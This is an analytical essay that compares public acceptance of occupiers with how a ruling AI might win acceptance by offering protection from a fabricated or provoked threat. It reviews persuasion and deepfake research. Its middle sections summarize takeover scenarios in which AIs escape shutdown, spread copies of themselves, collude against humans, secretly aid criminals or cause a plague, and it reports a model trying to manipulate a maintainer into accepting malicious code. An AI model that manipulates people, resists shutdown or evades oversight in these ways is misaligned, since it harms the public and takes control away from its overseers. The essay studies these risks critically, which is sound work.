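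These votes are weak evidence that Greenlanders had come to fear Russia and China more. After the Danish vote, Nielsen said it had been a difficult time, with many people worried about their country's future, and hoped for greater calm. The agreement most directly removed the danger of an American takeover. This resembles Tilly's protection racket, in which people pay to be safe from the protector, although Greenland gave up far less than Trump had first demanded and kept its own government. Trust in the United States has not recovered. "America broke our trust," the Greenlandic politician Aaja Chemnitz told Jonassen (2026), in *The Greenland-USA Conflict*, adding that it was up to the Americans to rebuild it.

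### Threat, trust and alternatives compared

| Place | Did people believe in the threat? | Did they trust the protector? | Did they have another protector? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crimea, 2014 | Many did | Most did, but few Tatars | Ukraine, which many feared |
| Separatist Donbas, 2014–2022 | Many did, once the shelling began | Opinion was divided | Ukraine, whose army was shelling them |
| Kherson and Zaporizhzhia, 2022 | Probably few | Probably few | The Ukrainian army |
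| Greenland, 2024–2026 | Some did | As an ally, in part; as a ruler, hardly anyone | Denmark and NATO |

The answers for Ukraine are partly guesses, because no survey included all three questions and people could not speak freely. But the difference between Crimea and Kherson is large enough to be informative. Russia told much the same story about Ukrainian Nazis in both places, but persuaded many people only in Crimea, where sympathy for Russia was already widespread. People in Kherson had also seen what eight years of Russian rule meant in Crimea and Donetsk.

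Access to other sources did not protect everyone from false claims. In early 2014 Crimeans could still watch Ukrainian channels and read whatever they liked online, but many preferred Russian television and believed it. Greenlanders heard officials they knew deny Trump's claims about ships, and they had little reason to believe a foreign president over those officials.

We can't tell from Greenland which of the last two questions matters more, because its people both distrusted American rule and had an alternative to it. A harder test would involve a population that feared a real enemy, distrusted the only power able to stop it, and had no one else to turn to. Cambodians in 1979 were close to that position, but nobody could ask them what they wanted.

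## How the argument has been applied to a ruling AI

Nobody has lived under a ruling AI, so the only cases to study are imagined. Since at least 2023, writers on AI risk have described how an AI might gain power by offering protection from something people fear. Most of these accounts are scenarios, which can clarify an argument but are not evidence that events would unfold that way. AI systems do not yet have that kind of power. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would need to become much better at long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown, among other things. Axios adds that some AI agents have recently acted maliciously on their own.

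### From a manufactured crisis to an offer of help

A short 2023 internet forum post gives the simplest version of the argument. A rogue AI creates or worsens a crisis, which could itself be the threat of rogue AI, and then presents itself as the only solution. Because people are frightened and in a hurry, they give it more freedom and access than they otherwise would. This is the protection racket Tilly described, run by an AI. The post assumes that the AI would be very persuasive, and does not explain why people would turn to it rather than to their own governments.

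In a June 2023 podcast interview, the researcher Carl Shulman discussed a more political route. The description of *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023) lists several ways an AI might take over, including offering technology and other advantages to countries that collaborate with it. This would not necessarily require deception. A government might accept simply because it feared its neighbour would accept first.

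War can also help an AI without making it look like a protector. In Joshua Clymer's story *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025), an AI helps cause a war between the United States and China, which distracts people from the AI's preparations.

### Rivalry between the United States and China

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published a much more detailed scenario, *AI 2027*, in 2025. Its introduction describes the scenario as one of many possible futures, not a recommendation. In the darker of its two endings, fear of China repeatedly leads Americans to trust an AI they have reason to distrust.

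In this story, safety researchers at an American company, OpenBrain, suspect that their best AI, Agent-4, is working against them. They want to stop using it, but a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve its own interests rather than OpenBrain's. Agent-5 offers officials a decisive victory over China, and they give it more autonomy.

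In 2028 Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons. Commanders put aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop. Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing, and the two countries' AIs have already agreed to support each other against the humans. By 2029 both countries have enormous new arsenals. Whether or not the warnings were accurate at first, they helped produce the danger they described, so the threat is at least partly provoked.

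This threat mainly persuades officials and generals. When China's leader offers major concessions in return for a pause, most of the American public supports negotiating. Ordinary people warm to the AI later, when it brings them new medicines, rapid growth and generous support for workers who lose their jobs. Similarly, in the American Zone of Germany, living conditions probably mattered more than fear of Moscow. By 2029, the year before the AI kills almost everyone, people in the story also know that the AIs could overpower them, so some of their apparent acceptance is acquiescence.

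In *AI 2027*, American officials worry that a rogue AI might escape and ally with a foreign adversary. A footnote compares such an AI to Hernán Cortés, who escaped from the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, allied with Tlaxcala and other rival cities, and destroyed the capital with mostly native armies. The Tlaxcalans had good reason to fear the Aztecs, and their alliance with Cortés won them some privileges, but Spain ended up ruling them too.

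### An AI that offers protection from the United States

In AI Futures Project's scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the American president orders an AI called Agent-4 shut down, but copies of it escape. Agent-4 then contacts leaders in several dozen countries and tells them that the United States shut it down because it refused to be a tool of American dominance. It admits that they should not trust it completely, but argues they should trust the United States even less. It says that if they run it on their own computers, they can keep up with the Americans and switch it off whenever they like.

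Agent-4 also secretly helps criminals and terrorists. Some governments then use it for policing and defence against hackers, and crime falls sharply. These governments do not know that, as in Tilly's racket, they are relying on the AI to solve a problem it helped cause. As the danger of war grows, many give it control of drone and missile targeting.

The United States responds by competing to be the protector. It threatens trade restrictions against any country that runs Agent-4, and offers to share 15 per cent of its AI computing power with countries that accept inspections. Its closest allies also get limited votes on some major decisions about AI. These allies all accept, but more than a dozen countries, including India, Brazil, Russia and Iran, refuse the inspections and begin using Agent-4 cautiously. Many people in these countries worry about depending on an AI they don't fully trust.

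The countries that already have a protector they trust turn the AI down, much as Greenlanders preferred Denmark and NATO to American rule. However, the scenario's author chose who would accept, so this agreement with the historical cases only makes the story more plausible. Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, says the events feel "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", but he still takes them seriously because similar things often happen in the group's simulation exercises. The players are also imagining what they would do, and may behave differently when their own country is at stake.

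### Four possible enemies

A ruling AI could point to a rival state, a rival AI, people who misuse AI, or a pandemic or other disaster as a common enemy. The occupation cases suggest five questions to ask about each. The answers below are judgements, since no one has observed any of these situations.

| Possible enemy | Is it external? | Would most people fear it? | Could the AI protect people? | Would they fear the AI less? | Is there another protector? |
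|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival state | Yes, unless the AI rules that state too | In some countries | Probably | Only if the rival seemed very dangerous | Armies, allies and AI under human control |
| A rival AI | Yes | Probably, after a serious attack | Perhaps better than people could | Doubtful, because the two are so alike | AI under human control |
| People who misuse AI | Often not | Probably | In part | Possibly | Police, and AI under human control |
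| A pandemic or other disaster | Yes, though no one is behind a natural one | Yes | In part | Probably, unless they suspected the AI of causing it | Governments and health services |

A rival state is the closest match to the Soviet Union after 1945. But it could justify AI rule over only part of the world, because an AI that governed everyone would have no rival states. People in different countries would also disagree about which state was dangerous.

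A rival AI would be outside every human group, so in principle it could frighten everyone equally. It might also be too fast or too capable for people to stop by themselves. But its attacks would be evidence that AIs can be destructive, so people would need strong reasons to believe that the AI protecting them was different. Cambodians had a similar problem in 1979, when the army that drove out the Khmer Rouge came from Vietnam, a country they had long distrusted.

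Criminals and terrorists who use AI often live among the people they threaten, and Edelstein expects internal threats to divide a population. Few people sympathize with someone planning a biological attack, so this threat might be less divisive than the ethnic conflicts he studied. However, a ruling AI would decide what counted as misuse and could treat attempts to switch it off as terrorism, much as the South Korean authorities treated Jeju as an enemy outpost.

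A pandemic frightens almost everyone and has no supporters. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as summarized by SuperSummary, tells a story in which an AI called Sable secretly causes a plague that gives people cancer. People devote all the world's AI chips to running a version of Sable because it can design a cure for each patient. A tenth of the population dies within six months, and the shortage of workers ends resistance to automation. Yudkowsky and Soares say these details are illustrative and that their only real prediction is that humanity would lose to a superintelligent AI built in an arms race. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) is a critical review of the book.

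The people in this story want a doctor rather than a ruler, so they might welcome an AI that cured them but resent it if it then tried to govern them. Kosovo Albanians similarly kept welcoming foreign soldiers after they had tired of foreign administrators. A disaster also ends eventually, which removes the reason for emergency powers.

In every row, people might get similar protection from AI they still controlled. Under the decision rule, such defences would have the same effect as Greenland's existing alliance, so AI rule would add little protection. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, raises a related objection in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He thinks the scenario gives extraordinary technology to only one side, and asks what would happen if the defenders had it too.

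Fear of the AI may be the biggest obstacle to accepting AI rule. In the original example, conquest would do a harm of 100, protection is worth 25 and the burden is 10. If the person also thinks that the ruling AI might turn on people and do as much harm as the enemy would, each percentage point of that risk adds 1 to the burden. They would therefore refuse AI rule if they put the risk above 15 per cent. A ruling AI would have to make people afraid of something else without making them much more afraid of AI.

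### How a ruling AI differs from a foreign army

A ruling AI might have much more influence than an occupier over what people believe. Even in Russian-held Kherson, some people found Ukrainian sources. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in September 2025, Kokotajlo discusses a future in which a few AI systems control both the robot armies and the information people see. People living under such systems might be unable to check independently whether a threat was real. Edelstein doubted in 2004 that occupiers could create a shared threat, but no occupier he studied had anything like this control. There is some experimental evidence on the separate question of whether an AI could persuade people.

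An AI would also have no public at home to tire of the occupation and no soldiers' families to answer to. It would still need electricity, chips and, at least at first, people to maintain them, but it could probably wait much longer than a democratic government could.

West Berliners could rely on American self-interest for protection, but an AI's interest in protecting people could disappear once it no longer needed them. In *AI 2027*, trade with people is useful to the robot economy at first, but a few years later people are in the way. Good early treatment would therefore be poor evidence of how the AI would behave later.

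A population can replace a foreign army by training its own, as Cambodia did before Vietnam withdrew. An AI could be much harder to replace if people had stopped doing the work themselves. Imagining the Digital Future's January 2026 essay *Algorithms used to align AIs with their human principals don't work 100%* describes a future in which AIs grow food, run factories, advise governments and guide armies, and then prove less loyal than they seemed. It suggests that people might lose control without noticing. In that case they would never have accepted AI rule, because they wouldn't have known they had a choice.

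A believable promise to leave may be the hardest condition for a ruling AI to meet. Occupiers already struggle to make one, and an AI would have no voters at home pressing it to go. In the 2026 scenario, Agent-4 promises governments that they can switch it off, but it has already spread copies of itself around the world. A ruler that cannot credibly promise to leave is more like the annexing regimes that Edelstein excluded than like the American occupations.

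The AIs in that scenario do make believable promises to each other. They design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce a deal between them. The author compares this to people accepting a government so that their neighbours cannot steal from them. The AIs can trust Consensus-1 because they built it, but many human leaders trust it wrongly and it eventually betrays them. According to AI Futures Project, the leaders make this mistake because they think the treaty is narrower than it is, are easier to trick than the AIs, and have few alternatives to war.

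An AI might have some advantages over a foreign army. It would have no soldiers to get drunk or loot homes, as occupying troops did in Austria. People might also feel less humiliated by a machine than by foreigners. In research reported in The Psychologist, participants rated losing their job to a robot as less threatening to their identity than losing it to another person. It isn't clear that the same would be true of losing self-government, which would happen to everyone in a country at once.

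### AI as the enemy that unites people

People might also unite against the AI instead of behind it. Jackson, Castelo and Gray ran the most relevant experiments, reported in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (2020). They suggested that robots make the differences between human groups seem smaller, because Christians and Muslims, for example, are both made of flesh and blood, unlike robots. They tested this in six studies with a reported total of 3,312 participants.

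| Study | Participants | What the researchers did | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 181 | Measured anxiety about robots and prejudice against other groups | People more anxious about robots were slightly less prejudiced (correlations of −0.16 to −0.25) |
| 2 | 323 | Gave people an article saying that robots were taking jobs, or one calling robots a fad | Anxiety about other groups was 0.12 after the first article and 0.17 after the second, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
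| 3 | 599 | Asked people to rate other groups as doctors, politicians or in-laws, and asked some to rate a humanoid robot too | Those who also rated a robot scored the human groups about 8 points higher out of 100 |
| 4 | 729 | Had people share out bonuses in an imaginary community, with or without robots | The average gap between White and Black workers was $1.29 with robots and $4.67 without |
| 5 | 583 | Had people write about robots, an anxious moment or breakfast | Those who wrote about robots identified with one more group on average, but were no less prejudiced overall |
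| 6 | 607 | Gave some people a text about robots marrying, taking jobs and running for office | Those people scored other groups about 5 points higher out of 100 |

Across the studies, Jackson and colleagues estimate a small effect, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Participants answered shortly after thinking about robots, so the effect may not last. In the third study, people may have rated immigrants more favourably as in-laws because they were comparing them with a robot, without feeling closer to humanity. The sixth study is more persuasive on this point because it also found that people felt closer to humanity as a whole. The effect in that study was similar among White, Black and Hispanic Americans.

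Outside the experiments, Jackson and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Across 37 countries, prejudice had increased more in those that automated fastest over 42 years, partly because unemployment rose. They suggest that robots may unite people who see them as a separate group, but divide people who see automation only as more competition for jobs. Later workplace research has also linked exposure to robots with job insecurity. In Vice's *No, Robots Aren't Going to Save Us From Racism*, Castelo said that robots "certainly aren't going to get rid of racism altogether", and that the effect would occur only if people knew that humanoid robots were replacing workers.

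In *Why having robot co-workers might make you less prejudiced*, written for a general audience, Jackson, Gray and Castelo (2020) compared robots to the aliens in the film *Independence Day*, whose attack unites humanity. The comparison goes further than their experiments, which presented robots as workers and colleagues rather than attackers or rulers. No participant had to decide whether to obey or resist a robot. The results suggest that people readily see robots as outsiders, which would be a problem for an AI trying to be accepted as on their side. Warning people about a rival AI could remind them that their own ruler isn't human either.

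*AI 2027* includes a version of this unity. When a newspaper reveals that Agent-4 may be out of control, European leaders hold summits demanding a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join in. In the darker ending, the United States carries on anyway because it doesn't want to lose its lead. To unite states, a common fear of AI would have to overcome their existing rivalries.

### The argument that China would win

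People already cite an outside threat to argue for accepting the risks of AI. In the United States, they argue that slowing AI development would let China win. *Beyond human control* (2025) quotes David Sacks, then President Trump's AI czar, saying that no American should accept a world in which China outcompetes the United States in AI. A month later he said that if Americans hobbled themselves with unnecessary regulations, China would take advantage and win. According to the article, this belief defined the government's approach to AI at the time more than any other.

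Critics answer that a race would be dangerous whoever was ahead, because a state that lost control of a powerful AI in its hurry would endanger its rivals and itself. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every field, until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project called in July 2026 for delaying superintelligence until 2040. The group does not think people can prevent superintelligence forever, but thinks a slower pace would give the world time to prepare.

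The disagreement depends partly on whether China would slow down too. If it would not, an American pause might give China the lead. That is a serious objection to stopping alone, but a weaker one to an agreement that both countries could verify. The disagreement also depends on how likely people are to lose control of advanced AI. Someone who thinks this is unlikely may reasonably worry more about China, while someone who thinks it is likely will see little value in winning, because the AI would end up in charge whichever country built it.

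China's progress in AI is real, so this is a presented threat, though the two sides disagree about whether the danger is exaggerated. The argument is that Americans should accept a risk from AI built by their own companies, and Sacks was not proposing that an AI govern them. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which fear of China leads from accepting that risk to being ruled by AI, first by preventing a pause in AI development and later by persuading generals to hand over control of weapons.

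The argument has no obvious end date, and neither did Dulles's condition for leaving Okinawa. A country could keep accepting new risks for as long as it believed a rival was close behind.

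## Whether an AI could make people believe in a threat

To get people to accept its rule because of a false threat, an AI would have to take four steps: produce a convincing claim, get people to believe it, keep them believing it despite contrary evidence, and turn their fear into acceptance. Researchers have measured the first step directly. They have measured the second and third mainly for other kinds of belief, such as opinions about policy. None of the experiments below measures the fourth.

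### Making a false claim look real

The SS needed a raiding party, a radio station and a body to fake a Polish attack at Gleiwitz in 1939. An AI could now make a video instead. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, tested whether viewers could tell real clips of a person speaking from clips made by seven recent video models. Viewers identified 52.6 per cent of the AI-made clips as fake. This is better than guessing, because they called only 24 per cent of the real clips fake. But they identified only 25.2 per cent of the clips from one model, which built its videos from a frame of real footage. That is close to the rate for real clips, so viewers apparently could not tell this model's output from real video.

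The clips lasted five seconds and had no sound, so viewers had few clues. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) reports a higher detection rate of 72 per cent among 195 people. These people misjudged more of the fakes than of the real videos, but were equally confident about both. Such confidence seems common. According to The Nation (2026), a majority of Americans in the spring 2026 Yale Youth Poll were highly confident that they could identify AI-made images and videos.

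Detection software did poorly too. Shykula and colleagues ran nine programs on their videos, and the programs scored between 44.0 and 69.7 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Much of the problem was old training data. After the researchers retrained the best program on clips from one newer video model, it scored at least 93.1 on three of the four commercial models, but only 69.9 on the fourth. Detectors can therefore improve with retraining, but an AI that kept changing how it made its videos might still evade them.

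AI can also invent people to vouch for a claim. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), mentions state-linked groups that used AI to build false identities and get jobs at Western companies. It adds that in a 2026 test by the institute, described in AISI's *Incident Report*, a model tried to manipulate a software maintainer into accepting malicious code.

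### Whether fakes change beliefs

The measured effects of deepfakes, AI-made recordings that seem to show someone doing or saying something they did not, are more modest than speculation about their harm would suggest. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of the research, notes that such speculation is abundant. In an experiment described by the psychology news site PsyPost, 6 per cent of participants falsely remembered an invented political event after reading about it. This rose to 14 per cent with an audio or video deepfake and 25 per cent with a better-quality one. The deepfakes changed political attitudes only a little for one of the two stories and not at all for the other.

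Warning people that a video is fake does not fully undo its effect. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) describes experiments in which people watched a deepfake of an official confessing to taking a bribe, then rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty). In one experiment, ratings averaged 2.14 without a warning and 0.62 when viewers were told beforehand that the video was fake. People who could not hear the confession averaged −0.29, so the warning removed more than half of the effect, but not all. The official was fictional, and some people may have treated the video as part of the story they were judging. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a similar result for politicians, who lost support even among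 viewers who suspected a fake.

In wars, people seem to judge recordings largely by who shares them. In March 2022 a crude deepfake showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling Ukrainians to surrender, but it was unlikely to fool many of them. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, studied a harder case from Sudan, the replies to an AI-made recording of the army's commander, General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, that circulated in March 2024. The man who posted it accused the general of organising an attack on civilians. Of 106 popular replies, 82.1 per cent expressed distrust, but only about a tenth of the reasons people gave were about AI. More often, they distrusted the man who had posted the recording. Some people thought it was real and defended what the general seemed to be saying.

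Popular replies on one platform do not represent a country, but they suggest that a fabricated threat would mainly convince people who already feared the supposed enemy or trusted the source. Russian television mainly convinced such people in Ukraine in 2014.

### Persuasion in conversation

An AI could also simply argue that a threat exists. In text conversations, AI already changes people's minds more effectively than skilled humans do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change in a group who had chatted about something non-political.

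| Human persuaders | Change they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

AI won even though the debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. It apparently won because it could supply more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

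The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how far people changed their minds, but it hardly mattered whether the claims were true. People were also poor at telling when their partner was making things up. Inventing evidence for an imaginary enemy might therefore make an AI little less persuasive, at least when nobody else is there to contradict it.

The effect had mostly faded five to ten months later, when 2,782 of the participants rated the policies again. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

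These were open attempts to change the minds of people who had agreed to take part. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a slower, less obvious method on 3,160 American voters. The voters first spent four weeks getting used to an AI assistant the researchers had built. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used an ordinary assistant, then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

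The eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income by about 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the covert campaign had a detectable effect, about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

One reason is that the subject rarely came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten people in the covert group never saw it mentioned. But people whose habits gave the assistant more openings heard more than twice as many of its arguments as people who gave it the fewest, and they were no more persuaded. Passing remarks seem to persuade people much less than a sustained argument does, even when they hear them often.

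### What this means for a slow campaign of fear

An AI that slipped occasional warnings about an enemy into conversations about work or cooking would probably frighten few people. The assistant had few chances to argue even about a current war, since the war in Iran came up in only 0.7 per cent of conversations. People also noticed the covert arguments, and they rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Cruder attempts are even easier to spot. Velez and colleagues recount that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

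However, this result is better evidence against a hidden campaign than against an open one. A ruling AI could warn people openly, as governments do, and worried people might then ask it about the danger themselves. That would give it the long conversations that Velez's assistant rarely had. The experiment also changed only one assistant, while participants could read and watch whatever else they liked. A ruler that also controlled the news could repeat its warning everywhere, and people who disliked its assistant might have no other to switch to.

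Some writers doubt that the large effects found in experiments carry over to real life. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, points out that every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use this technology, but finds no evidence of it working outside studies. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks real influence may be harder to achieve than the experiments suggest. These doubts are reasonable for today's chatbots, which have to compete for attention, but they apply less to an AI that already governs.

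Neither experiment tested whether people would come to fear an enemy. Fear might be easier to produce than support for a policy, because people pay attention to threats to their families. It might also be harder, because people often have their own ideas about which countries are dangerous.

Conspiracy theories are a closer comparison, since many of them describe a hidden enemy. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The AI argued either for or against the theory, and it could raise or lower belief in it. People who heard the case for the conspiracy reported more trust in AI than those who heard the case against it.

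But later corrections reversed the effect, and the AI was much less effective at promoting conspiracies when the researchers told it to use only accurate information. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. People under a ruling AI could not count on these safeguards, because the AI might set its own instructions and control whether anyone heard a correction.

An AI might also find it easier to make people doubt that they are already protected than to make them more afraid. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with an AI made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, but did not make them more confident when the AI took their side. If the same is true of people's views about security, an AI might do better by attacking their trust in their army and allies, as Trump did in Greenland.

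### From fear to acceptance

Under the decision rule, a person persuaded to accept a ruler may refuse again as the effect of the persuasion fades. Suppose the person in the original example puts the chance of conquest without the AI (q0) at 0.10. Protection is then worth 5, and the person refuses a ruler whose burden is 10. If a conversation raised q0 by 13 percentage points, about as much as AI changed people's views on policy, protection would be worth 18 and the person would accept. If that increase later shrank to 2 points, protection would be worth 7 and the person would refuse again. An AI might therefore have to keep repeating its warnings. The numbers are only illustrative, because agreeing with a policy is different from expecting an invasion.

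The closest evidence on whether AI can move people to act comes from the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a non-political chat, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. Neither effect was detectable when participants had another chance to donate about four and a half months later. Donating a few pence is also a much smaller step than giving up self-government.

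People can find an argument convincing and still object to who is making it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked people in the United States and Britain whether political outreach that used AI was legitimate, and report that people marked it down both for trying to persuade and for using AI. If people resent a political campaign for using AI, they may well resent an AI that tells them they need it as a ruler. The occupation cases also suggest that fear alone is not enough to make people accept foreign rule. Greenlanders, for example, were wary of Russia and China but did not want American rule.

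### Checks on a false threat

People usually have several ways to find out that a threat is false. Another government can deny the threat or publish evidence against it. A denial from the supposed enemy will not reassure people who already fear that country, so they need to hear it from someone they trust, as Greenlanders did from Danish officials.

Satellite images and witness accounts can contradict even a powerful government's claims. On 28 February 2026 a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed about 175 people, most of them children. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) describes how journalists used satellite images and videos to investigate who had fired it. Several news organizations reported that a US military investigation later concluded that the United States was responsible.

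The war also showed how easily outsiders can lose access to this evidence. At the US government's request, Planet Labs, a large satellite company, stopped releasing its images of the Middle East to the public. CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that investigators used other material to keep challenging official accounts. An Iranian news outlet posted a fake satellite image of a devastated American base in Qatar. According to an AFP report carried by Dawn, the clues that exposed it included nonsensical coordinates and an invisible watermark from Google's AI. Some people also posed online as independent investigators. AI-made pictures of the war reached *Der Spiegel* and several other German outlets, according to The Decoder.

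Other AI systems could help, but today's chatbots are unreliable at spotting fakes. *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026), a study for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested three leading chatbots on videos from OpenAI's video tool Sora. When the videos had no watermark, the chatbots failed to recognize them as AI-made in 78 to 95 per cent of prompts. Checking what an AI tells people may be easier. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could ask a chatbot the same questions repeatedly and notice when its answers became more political. The auditors would need independent access to the AI, and it would have to give them the same answers it gives everyone else.

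General distrust of AI protects people less than one might expect. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which labeling policy messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, although most people believed the labels. People may even be less guarded with an AI than with a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change its mind, and it persuaded them more.

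People may also trust a familiar assistant more than AI in general. Participants in the basic income experiment rated their trust in the assistant at 3.27 out of 5 early on and 3.42 after four weeks, which was higher than their trust in AI overall. The covert arguments then did not measurably reduce that trust, even though people noticed some bias. But these paid volunteers were rating an assistant that helped them plan trips and check facts, and they might have had much less trust in an AI that governed them.

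Distrust can also lead people to reject real evidence. In 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol dismissed a genuine recording of himself as AI-made. Only 1.9 per cent of the replies that Mohamed studied came from people who believed him, partly because others thought AI could not yet fake such a complicated conversation. AI has improved a great deal since, so this excuse may now be more convincing. People who doubted every recording would be harder to frighten with a fake, but also harder to warn about a real attack or their own ruler.

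### If one AI controlled most communication

These checks depend on people having access to sources other than the ruler. An AI that controlled most communication might cut people off from such sources more thoroughly than Russia did in Kherson, and could also answer each person's doubts individually. The table gives a judgement of how well each check would hold up.

| Check | Against a fabricated threat | Against a provoked threat | If one AI controlled most communication |
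|---|---|---|---|
| Other governments | Can publish contrary evidence | Would confirm the danger, but might blame the AI | Could survive abroad, if any remained independent, but few people might hear them |
| Satellites and other sensors | Would show no troops or damage | Would show real troops | Useful only if people could see the data by another route |
| Witnesses | Could deny claims about their own area | Would confirm the danger | Word of mouth would survive, mostly for local events |
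| Other AI systems | Might find errors and fakes | Would confirm the danger | Would survive only on computers the AI did not control |
| Distrust of AI | Would make some people doubt the claim | Would weaken as other evidence confirmed it | Would survive, but would not tell people what was true |

Witnesses would probably be the hardest to silence. People in a town can see that nobody has bombed it, and they can tell their neighbours without using a phone. But an AI could avoid this problem by claiming that the danger is far away, for example at a border or in a secret laboratory. Few people could check such a claim in person, and those who lived near the place might have no way to tell everyone else.

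Waiting is also a weak check on whether a threat is real. If a predicted invasion never comes, people may conclude that the warning was false, but the AI can say that its protection worked. A peaceful year under the AI's rule is evidence that q1 in the decision rule is low. It is much weaker evidence about q0, the chance of conquest if the AI gave up power. South Koreans learned more about that kind of risk in 1950, when the North invaded after American troops had left. People under a ruling AI might never get such a test, and arranging one would be dangerous.

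### Why a provoked threat would pass

A provoked threat would survive most of these checks because the danger would be real. Suppose a ruling AI moved missiles close to a neighbouring country and the neighbour responded by massing troops. Corrections can reverse a false belief, as in the conspiracy experiments, but the belief that the neighbour was preparing for war would be true.

Sceptics would have to show that the AI had caused the danger, which is much harder than showing that a video is fake. Dated satellite images might show which side moved first, but that side may have been responding to something else. The best evidence would be the AI's own plans and orders, which it would probably control. The neighbour could say it was only defending itself, but people afraid of its army would have little reason to believe it.

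Provoking a threat would also be riskier for the AI than inventing one. The neighbour might attack, and a war could destroy the power stations and data centres that the AI needed. An AI that cared about its survival might therefore prefer to exaggerate an existing danger, and people could then find some real evidence of that danger.

A fabricated threat can also provoke a real one. If a false report of an attack led one country to mobilize, its neighbour might mobilize in response. The lie would only have to be believed for a few days. Bellingcat's findings about the staged roadside bomb in Donetsk, for example, came out only after Russia had invaded.
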